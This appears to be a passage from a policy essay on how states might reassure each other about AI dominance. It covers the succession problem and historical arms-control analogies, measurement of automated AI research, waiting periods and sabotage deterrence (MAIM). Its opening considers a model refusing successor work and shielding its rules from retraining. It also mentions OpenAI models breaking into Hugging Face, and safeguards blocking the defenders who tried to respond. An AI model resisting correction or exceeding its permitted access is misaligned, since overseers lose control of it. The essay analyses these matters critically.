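Several of these devices bind particular models or weapons, but AI systems already help to develop new AI systems. Suppose a model follows a rule against helping to dominate other states. Its owner could ask it for something harmless, such as a faster training method, and use the result to train a successor without the rule. The old model would not have broken its rule. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem.

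One possible solution is for the model to refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same rule, including this refusal. Every generation would have to pass the rule on correctly, and if each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that the rule survives ten generations is only about 60 per cent. The owner could also avoid using a model with the rule and rely on engineers or an older model instead. Penalties for the state's own conduct, such as the loss of chips abroad, avoid part of the problem because they apply whichever model the state uses.

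Even if the solution worked, it might not be desirable. Developers want to be able to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong, which could be harder if the model protected one of its rules from change. Someone could also use the same technique to lock in bad principles. An American AI that nobody could retrain might frighten the Chinese government more than one that obeyed the US government.

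### The Baruch Plan

The United States has held a comparable lead before. In June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it would give them up on certain conditions. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an international authority to own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and promote peaceful uses, with atomic plants spread around the world. The plan thus combined limits on domination with benefit sharing. No great power would have been able to veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules.

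The problem was the order of the steps. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working, and it would release its technical knowledge in stages. Until then it would keep its monopoly, while the Soviet Union put its uranium under the authority's control and gave up trying to build a bomb. If the United States changed its mind before the last stage, the Soviet Union would be worse off than if it had refused. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and adding enforcement measures afterwards, which would have left the United States disarmed and unable to check whether anyone else was building a bomb. OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, says that Gromyko also refused to give up the veto.

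The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, based on Stalin's files, reports that Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. At the end of the year, ten of the twelve members of the UN commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Moscow could therefore expect to lose any vote on punishment, which helps explain why it wanted to keep the veto.

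A different order might not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Still, the plan shows a weakness in promises by the stronger side. They tend to fall due last, after the weaker side has given up its alternatives. Baruch argued that a country about to surrender a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". He evidently meant the United States, but the Soviet Union had at least as good a claim to reassurance.

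### What could be shared

The main kinds of benefit sharing differ in how easily the giver can take the benefit back.

| What the leader shares | What the recipient gains | How the leader could withdraw it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Income to spend as it chooses | Stop paying | Small, unless the recipient spends it on weapons |
| Use of models over a network | Help with medicine, teaching and research | Close the account | Misuse, though the provider can watch for it |
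| Computing power | The means to run models and perhaps train them | Cut off the service, or refuse to replace old chips | Dangerous models trained by the recipient |
| Technology, including model weights and training methods | The ability to carry on alone | Not possible, though it can withhold later versions | Permanent spread, with safeguards that anyone can remove |

The best-known proposal for sharing profits is the "windfall clause", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020. An AI company would promise in advance to give away a large share of its profits if they ever reached a level such as 1 per cent of the world's economic output, which is now more than a trillion dollars a year. Companies might sign because they are unlikely to have to pay, and could easily afford it if they did.

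The clause is weak reassurance for a rival state. The company's own government could forbid payments to an adversary, or take the company over. The money would also arrive only after AI had made somebody very powerful, so the recipient would still be relying on a distant promise.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international AI agency that would promote research, share benefits, set safeguards and check that countries followed them. Only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. Refusing to sell would therefore be effective, as long as training a leading model still took huge numbers of chips.

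Governments outside the supply chain could also see the scheme as a means of control. In the most ambitious stage of Belfield's proposal, the United States and its allies would develop frontier AI in a joint project, and agreements with adversaries would come in its last phase. Beijing already complains about exclusive clubs and would probably see this project as another one.

Patell and Guest (2026) suggest, more modestly, that American diplomats emphasise uses of AI that would also benefit adversaries, such as eradicating diseases. This could make American progress look less like a pure loss to China. But a government that expects to be dominated will not care much about benefits such as better vaccines.

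In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Beijing presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

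These offers may ease other countries' fear of American dominance, but they give Washington no evidence about what China would do with a decisive lead. An American official could easily see them as a bid for influence.

### Dependence and the spread of danger

A country that builds its hospitals and tax offices around a foreign model gives the provider a new way to coerce it, so sharing AI can increase the power it was supposed to make tolerable. Relying on a foreign model can also be risky when the provider has no hostile intentions. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the Security Council that they used an open Chinese model instead.

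Sharing a model's weights reduces dependence more than other kinds of sharing, because nobody can cut off recipients' access to their own copy. Recipients would still depend on others for chips and newer versions, and they might worry about hidden instructions in a rival's model. Sharing weights also does the most to spread dangerous capabilities, because once the weights are public, the developer cannot stop anyone from removing the safeguards.

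Nuclear technology raised the same problem. In his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and other nuclear material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would guard it and distribute it for peaceful uses, especially electricity. The U.S. State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a confidential draft from 1956, reports that Eisenhower thought this could begin without a complete system of worldwide inspection. It also credits the speech with countering a successful Soviet campaign to ban nuclear weapons, so generosity was not the only motive.

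Moscow objected in April 1954 that the contributions would be too small to reduce the amount of material going into weapons. Eisenhower had not helped his case by saying in the same speech, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, that the American stockpile "increases daily". The Soviet note added that power stations also produce material for bombs, so spreading them would increase the world's supply. A month later *Pravda* called the plan a further step in the atomic arms race, according to the CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal*.

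The Americans answered that they had never meant the plan as disarmament, and that safeguards could stop countries from diverting the material. They dismissed the Soviet alternative, a ban on using nuclear weapons, as a "paper promise" that might tempt an aggressor. By the end of 1954 the Soviet Union had stopped insisting on the ban as a condition for talks. It eventually joined the agency, partly because it did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy worldwide.

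The Soviet warning about power stations was fair, although Moscow later supported India and other developing countries when they opposed the agency's safeguards. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Atoms for Peace gave many countries something they wanted, but the United States gave up very little of its military power, so the Soviet Union had no reason to fear it less. A developer that offered free medical models to the world while building military ones would probably get a similar response from Beijing.

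### Reagan's offer at Reykjavik

President Reagan went further in October 1986, when he offered to share a military technology. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) researched defences against nuclear missiles, including defences based in space. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had suggested that the United States might strike first and use these defences to stop the retaliation. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 11 October, Reagan replied at their meeting in Reykjavik that this was not the American objective, and offered a treaty that would eliminate ballistic missiles and share the benefits of the defences.

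Reagan also appealed to his country's record, saying that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it had offered to put them under international control. "We could have dictated to the whole world, but we didn't," he said, and Gorbachev moved on to his next question.

At the end of the meeting Gorbachev said that he could not take the offer to share seriously, because the Americans would not let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories. Giving away their most advanced inventions would be "a second American Revolution", he said, and he did not expect to see one. Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

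Gorbachev wanted an immediate limit under which both sides would keep SDI research inside laboratories and test nothing in space for ten years, while they destroyed their strategic weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the next day shows Reagan repeating that the defences would be available to the Soviet side. Gorbachev warned that if an agreement had a winner and a loser, the loser would try to undermine it. In the Soviet record, published as the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), he offered to sign within two minutes if Reagan accepted the limit. Reagan refused, saying that his critics at home would accuse him of breaking his promise on SDI, and the talks ended.

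Gorbachev also told Reagan that SDI was not a military concern, because the Soviet Union had another way to respond. He may have been bluffing, but the remark makes it harder to say how much he feared the system. It is easier to explain why he preferred a promise not to test in space to a promise to share the system. Soviet radars and satellites could watch for tests in space while both sides were disarming. The United States would not have to share the system until about ten years later, under another president. Reagan himself said that the leaders of that time might abandon it as too expensive, and they could just as easily have kept it to themselves.

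Gorbachev's remark about milk factories suggests judging promises about AI by what the leading state already withholds. According to Roytburg, looser controls on chip exports were among Xi's main requests when he visited Washington in September 2026. If the United States promised to share superintelligence, a Chinese official could point to those controls and give Gorbachev's answer. The promise would be more believable if the United States first sold China some chips for civilian uses that it could verify. But this would give up part of the American lead, and a president who agreed to it would be accused, as Reagan feared he would be, of giving away what he had promised to keep.

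## Reassurance about sudden jumps from automated AI research

To judge a rival's promises, a government needs to know roughly how far ahead the rival is. Automated AI research, the use of AI systems to improve AI systems, could make that knowledge out of date within months.

States fear that a developer will train a strong model and use it for AI research before anyone outside the company knows the model exists. The model would speed up the research, so the next model would arrive sooner and speed it up further. Other countries would see only the products on sale, so they would find out too late to catch up or protect themselves.

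Researchers call automated AI research recursive self-improvement. Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it is a matter of degree. At one end, companies have used models for years to write code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor without human intervention, and that successor would do the same. Amodei thinks AI can't yet do the latter but may be able to soon.

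### How a small lead could grow

AI progress accelerates only if, with each new model, the speed of research grows by a larger factor than the work needed for the next model. Suppose the first new model takes six months, each model doubles the speed of research, and each generation needs one and a half times as much work as the last. The second generation then takes four and a half months, the third about three and a half, and the fourth about two and a half. If each generation instead needed three times as much work, progress would slow down despite AI's help, with the second generation taking nine months and the third more than thirteen.

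A follower on the faster path might start three months behind the leader. When the leader finishes its first new model, the follower is halfway to its own. By month 20 the leader has finished six generations and the follower four, so the same three-month gap now amounts to two generations of models. The pattern could not last, because new generations would soon take no time, and the follower might narrow the gap by copying or spying. Still, the example shows how a lead that looks harmless could become dangerous even if it stays three months long.

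Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, argues that the loop has already begun and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and trying again, which AI now does well. Anthropic regularly tests how much its latest model can speed up a small training program. In May 2025 the model averaged a threefold speedup, and by April 2026 a newer one reached about 52-fold. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

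### What could slow it down

Experiments take time to run, however clever the researcher. If half the time on a project is spent waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the whole project runs only about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could at most double the project's speed.

Computing power may also run short. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which progress on longer tasks depends on growth in computing power, so progress would slow if that growth slowed. However, the model assumes there will be no explosion driven by software alone, so it can't serve as evidence against one.

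AI's abilities are also uneven. Anthropic accepts that its models remain much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked several models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If people still have to make the important choices, they will limit the pace of AI research.

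*Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) gives what seems a fair assessment. Research at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed without running short of compute, which counts against the view that limited compute makes extra research labour nearly worthless. But a shortage could appear later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but is only moderately more confident than before that an intelligence explosion would follow.

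### What the measurements show

METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then has models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

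The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of task length also don't mean equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

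In the second of two reports called *Research acceleration*, published in November, OpenAI (2026) estimated that its agents finished 46 per cent of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Results varied widely by task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

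These tasks are closer to real research than METR's, but researchers choose which ones to give an agent. The success rate could rise because they have learned which tasks suit an agent, or fall because they have become more ambitious. The first report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out the unclear cases. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

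Neither measure shows how much faster models are improving. METR staff tried to estimate this during eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared progress since October 2025 with the previous year and a half. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

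METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate progress on the judgement that research also needs. It is good evidence that AI is speeding up research, but not that the process has become explosive.

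### Why counting chips is not enough

Much of the work on verification starts with chips, but a developer can also improve its models by finding better algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

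*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, six months of progress would help a state as much as having nearly two and a half times as many chips. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range of 16 to 60 times a year, but that range is for matching a capability that someone else has already reached.

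Limits on the size of training runs would therefore go out of date as algorithms improved. A year after states signed a treaty banning runs above 10²⁶ operations, they could train a model within the limit that would have needed six times as many operations at signing. To have the same effect, the limit would have to fall by a factor of six every year, and by more if AI was speeding up the search for better algorithms.

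Counting chips also shows little about how a developer uses them. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of possible cyberattack abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. A foreign inspector reading the power meters might not have noticed that the company had sharply cut work on its most capable model.

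Chip counts still help identify states that have too few chips to run many experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a state with enough chips to build today's leading models can't use a chip count to prove that no sudden jump is under way.

### Six months of silence

Suppose a developer releases no new model for six months and publishes nothing about its internal ones. At the start, its best internal model matches the best public model, with a time horizon of 27 hours, meaning it can do tasks of that length half the time. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 6 ÷ 3.6, or about 3.2, over the six months. The developer would then have a model with a time horizon of about 86 hours, or roughly two working weeks.

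This assumes that one developer's internal progress follows METR's trend for public models, that the trend continues beyond the task lengths METR has tested, and that the developer has no hidden head start. The answer changes a lot if any of these assumptions is wrong.

| Assumption | Growth in six months | Time horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months, no head start | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
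| Doubling every 3.6 months, with a two-month head start | 4.7 times the public model | 126 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months, as in an earlier trend | 1.8 times | 49 hours |
| Doubling every 1.8 months, because AI has sped up research | 10 times | 272 hours |

A model that can do two weeks of software work does not give its developer a decisive strategic advantage, but a rival can't tell which row of the table applies. In the last row, models can do tasks of nearly seven weeks, and a developer in that position would be improving its models at twice the current rate. Even a government that thinks this case unlikely may plan for it, because it would have little time to react if the case turned out to be real.

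### What a developer could disclose

Developers could regularly publish measures of how far AI has automated their research. OpenAI says it and other companies should be required to do this. A rival could then watch for warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of tasks that agents finish alone or in how fast test scores improve.

A low figure would be the most reassuring, but a developer hiding a jump would also publish a low figure. High figures are easier to believe because they alarm rivals and regulators, though a company may also exaggerate to impress investors. The figures published so far have been alarming, and a Chinese official who reads that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed has more reason to worry.

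Even accurate figures can mislead through their wording. In August 2026, the public version of an Anthropic report put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

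Readers of METR's assessment also had to take much on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The precaution is reasonable, but the redacted evidence is what a foreign government would most want to see, and the Chinese government would be among the last to receive it.

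Disclosing internal deployment would address the six-month silence more directly. A developer would report when it had a model stronger than its public ones, how the model scored on agreed tests, and whether researchers were using it to improve other models. It could express the gap between the internal and public models in months. On METR's trend, an internal model with twice the time horizon of the best public one is 3.6 months ahead. If developers had to report every three months, the time horizon would grow about 1.8-fold unseen between reports, instead of 3.2-fold over six months.

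Once the developer released a model, a rival could check some of these reports by testing the model and comparing the results with the scores declared months earlier. Several accurate declarations would make the next one more believable. But a rival could not check models that were never released this way, and safety training before release might change the scores.

Reporting that a model has crossed an agreed danger line would be harder, because experts disagree about whether models have crossed such lines. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Two hostile governments are unlikely to settle such a question if an evaluator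 with unusual access can't.

A developer could also give notice before using a model to build its successor. This is the nearest equivalent to announcing a military exercise. However, a rival could not detect a breach, because it can't see a model writing code inside a data centre. It is also hard to define when such use begins, since researchers use new models for small jobs from the first day. A workable rule might require notice only for certain uses, such as letting a model choose and run experiments without a person approving them.

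### Waiting periods

Giving notice warns a rival that something is about to happen, and adding a waiting period also delays it. The idea of delay gained support after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the world might have to pace AI development so that society had time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

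On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

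Amodei made a more specific proposal in November. A developer that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Meanwhile, Anthropic would adopt its own 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed a large training run by six weeks.

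Research would continue with the previous model during the wait, so the delay would be shorter than the wait. If the new model would make research 20 per cent faster, a 60-day wait delays research by only 10 days, because the same work would have taken 50 days with the new model. If the new model would double the speed, the same wait delays research by 30 days. The rule therefore causes the longest delay when the jump is largest, which is useful in a measure against sudden jumps.

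The delays add up over several generations but remain modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how fast AI may develop. In the model, a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two".

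Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reached similar figures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, even on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement from January 2027. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland stresses that these are middle estimates from wide ranges, but does not think a 60-to-90-day wait is nearly enough.

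Developers could also avoid the rule by improving their models in small steps. Ten successive models, each 10 per cent better than the last, would add up to a 2.6-fold improvement, though perhaps none would count as significantly more capable than its predecessor.

Other critics object to the whole approach. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days so inadequate that it is almost meaningless, and wants developers to stop. After an earlier call from Anthropic for a slowdown, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed and that there was "zero chance" of the industry slowing down. Another common criticism is that the regulations Anthropic favours would protect it from competition, but Amodei told Fortune (2026) that the company's proposals try to slow frontier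 companies while helping smaller ones.

### A wait that a rival cannot see

If Congress adopted the 90-day wait and American developers obeyed it, a Chinese analyst could read the law but not see what the developers did with their newest models. From outside, a developer that was waiting would look the same as one secretly using its best model to build the next, because both would have a strong model and busy data centres and would announce nothing.

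The law would still offer some reassurance, because it would create penalties and employees could report violations. Amodei also wants independent evaluators inside each company, with nearly the same access as its staff. However, they would answer to American institutions, and the analyst might suspect that the government would exempt its own projects or tell an evaluator to keep quiet. The law would be better evidence that Washington was worried about its companies than that it was holding back against China.

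The length of the wait also matters. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also opposes a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wants to keep export controls on China. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that the wait is meant to be shorter than the American lead. Such a wait might make an accident or a loss of control less likely, but it would not show that the United States was willing to give up its advantage.

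Lifland would have the United States go much further and pause AI research at once, partly to show China that it was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. He argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a pause by the United States alone could not last long enough. A long pause would require a greater sacrifice than a 90-day wait and would therefore be more convincing. But if the United States released no new models for a year, a suspicious rival could think it was hoarding them, unless inspectors could confirm that the research had stopped.

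A short wait before a developer uses a new model to speed up AI research would be easier to believe if it began only when the developer released the model to the public. Foreign governments would then have 60 to 90 days to test the model themselves before the developer could legally use it for that research. They still could not confirm that the developer had waited, but they would know how strong the model was. However, the developer would have to release a powerful model before it had much experience of using it. The wait might also help a close competitor catch up, so the leading companies would probably accept such a rule only if their rivals did too.

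## Reassurance against sabotage and preventive attack

A government that suspects a rival of hiding a sudden jump in AI may act before it has proof. It could sabotage the rival's programme by covertly hacking or damaging it, or launch a preventive attack, striking now because it expects to be weaker later. The leading state therefore has something to fear too. If it expects an attack, it has reason to hide its data centres, hurry its research and say less about both, which would alarm its rivals.

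Analysts in Washington already discuss such attacks openly. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, recommends that American officials use a simulated crisis to work out when and how they might try to keep China from building AGI. It also recommends that, after a surprise Chinese breakthrough, the government consider even military strikes on the data centres involved. Data centres have also become targets in ordinary conflicts. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

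### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known theory of AI sabotage presents it as a way to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. They expect that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, because it could not trust any promise about how the rival would use it.

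*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state's bid for an AI monopoly would lead rivals to sabotage its AI projects. The clearest case is an "intelligence recursion," which the paper defines as fully automated AI research, as distinct from research in which AI only assists people.

A state would first spy on a rival's AI project, then have its hackers or agents covertly sabotage training runs. If the rival carried on, the state would move to open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's power supply, and as a last resort to physical attacks such as missile strikes.

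A government considering a bid for monopoly would expect to spend billions on a project that its rivals would wreck, so it should decide not to start. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to make the attempt fail. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points out that MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project.

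All this assumes that AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja think they are, because the leading projects need huge data centres that developers can't easily put underground, most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Barnett and Scher list some precedents for sabotage: the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's, and the United States sabotaged North Korea's. These cases show that governments will sabotage a weapon they fear. But each target was either much weaker than the attacker or already at war with it, and North Korea still built nuclear weapons. We can infer little from these cases about how China or the United States would respond to sabotage by the other.

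To make the arrangement safer, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggest that states build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. States would also agree on how to tell dangerous projects from ordinary uses of AI, and eventually inspect each other's sites. However, a president may find it easier to order an attack on a remote site because it would kill hardly anyone.

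### Thresholds, alarms and targets

Three RAND analysts, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), objected almost at once in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that there is no obvious point at which a state should attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable threshold and that a somewhat vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that vague threats deter, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

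The line Hendrycks and Khoja draw at the start of a recursion, when AI research becomes fully automated, looks less clear now than it did in 2025. OpenAI's agents already finish many research tasks without help, while people still choose the goals. If full automation arrives gradually, a foreign government may not be able to say which day a recursion began. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take only days or weeks.

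A rival would also have to detect recursive self-improvement. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than those who proposed MAIM acknowledge. Sarah Kreps, in a collection with colleagues, thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got.

Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival's project has broken the rules, and that spies and satellites raise an alarm for 70 per cent of projects that have broken them and 10 per cent of those that have not. Only about 27 per cent of alarms would then be correct. A government that attacked on every alarm would usually hit a project that had stayed within the rules.

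Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr writes in a later essay that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets that matter are a few enormous data centres. Both views could be right, because delaying one training run takes far fewer strikes than crippling a whole industry. But if leading models need less computing than outsiders have assumed, as Kaplan reported in December 2026, an attacker may not know which buildings to hit.

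The RAND analysts worried most about how governments would behave under such a system. Governments would scrutinise each other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia". A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could block any later attack, so its rivals would want to strike early. The analysts warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Their proposals at least add a series of limited steps, and talks about what counts as going too far. Their reply is partly fair, but they also say that if talks fail, a state can use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. Covert sabotage works by looking like an accident, so the rival's engineers may blame a failed training run on a bug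 and miss the warning.

Conversely, once governments have announced that they sabotage each other's AI, engineers may suspect an attack when the cause is an ordinary bug. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead of Hugging Face, the Chinese government could easily have mistaken the break-in for American sabotage.

### The other half of a threat

A state that takes the threat seriously will hold back only if holding back keeps it safe. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this in *Arms and Influence* (1966). If you threaten to shoot a man who takes one more step, he has a reason to stop only if he believes you won't shoot him once he stops.

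To apply this to MAIM, suppose a successful bid for superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and an ordinary AI industry is worth 50. Sabotage reduces either value to zero. The bid takes one year, but a state that holds back faces the risk every year that its rivals may attack it by mistake. The table shows what happens if the rivals demand strong, moderate or weak evidence before attacking.

| Evidence that rivals demand | Chance of stopping a real bid | Chance each year of attacking a state that is holding back | Value of racing | Value of holding back for five years |
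|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 3% | 40 | 43 |
| Moderate | 70% | 10% | 30 | 29.5 |
| Weak | 85% | 30% | 15 | 8 |

The patient rivals stop the fewest bids, but theirs is the only policy under which the state does better by holding back. The nervous rivals stop more bids, but they attack a restrained state so often that it might as well race. Besides causing the occasional unjust attack, false alarms could therefore remove a state's reason to obey.

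A state that holds back must also be left with something worth keeping. Rehman and colleagues object that a state would lose about as much by halting AI development as it would from a successful attack on its programme. In the example, if an ordinary AI industry were worth only 25, the state would race against moderately careful rivals even if those rivals never made a mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja would limit the threat of attack to especially risky methods, which leaves a state free to develop AI in other ways. That answers the objection, as long as both sides agree on which methods are too risky.

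A state could make its assurance more believable by publishing a list of what it would not attack and by asking the rival for an explanation before acting. It could also stay out of the computers of ordinary AI companies, but this is hard to prove, because a back door that hackers planted for emergencies looks the same as one they plan to use soon. The rival will also know that sabotaging its commercial AI would help the other state's companies.

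### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios in which AGI might lead to a preventive war and judge the probability low in absolute terms. They consider four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that a state expects;
- how well different forms of attack would work;
- what those attacks would cost;
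- whether the state thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the conclusion that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater still if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaders are more likely to think they have time to catch up.

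Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warns that advisers who tell politicians how powerful AI could become may help them prepare, but may also give them the beliefs that make an attack attractive.

RAND's exercises and models also suggest that these beliefs matter. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants advised a simulated national security adviser during an AI crisis. Those who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Root's 2026 models became less stable when they included AI-designed "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first. Exercises and models can't establish what a president would do, but the results are at least consistent.

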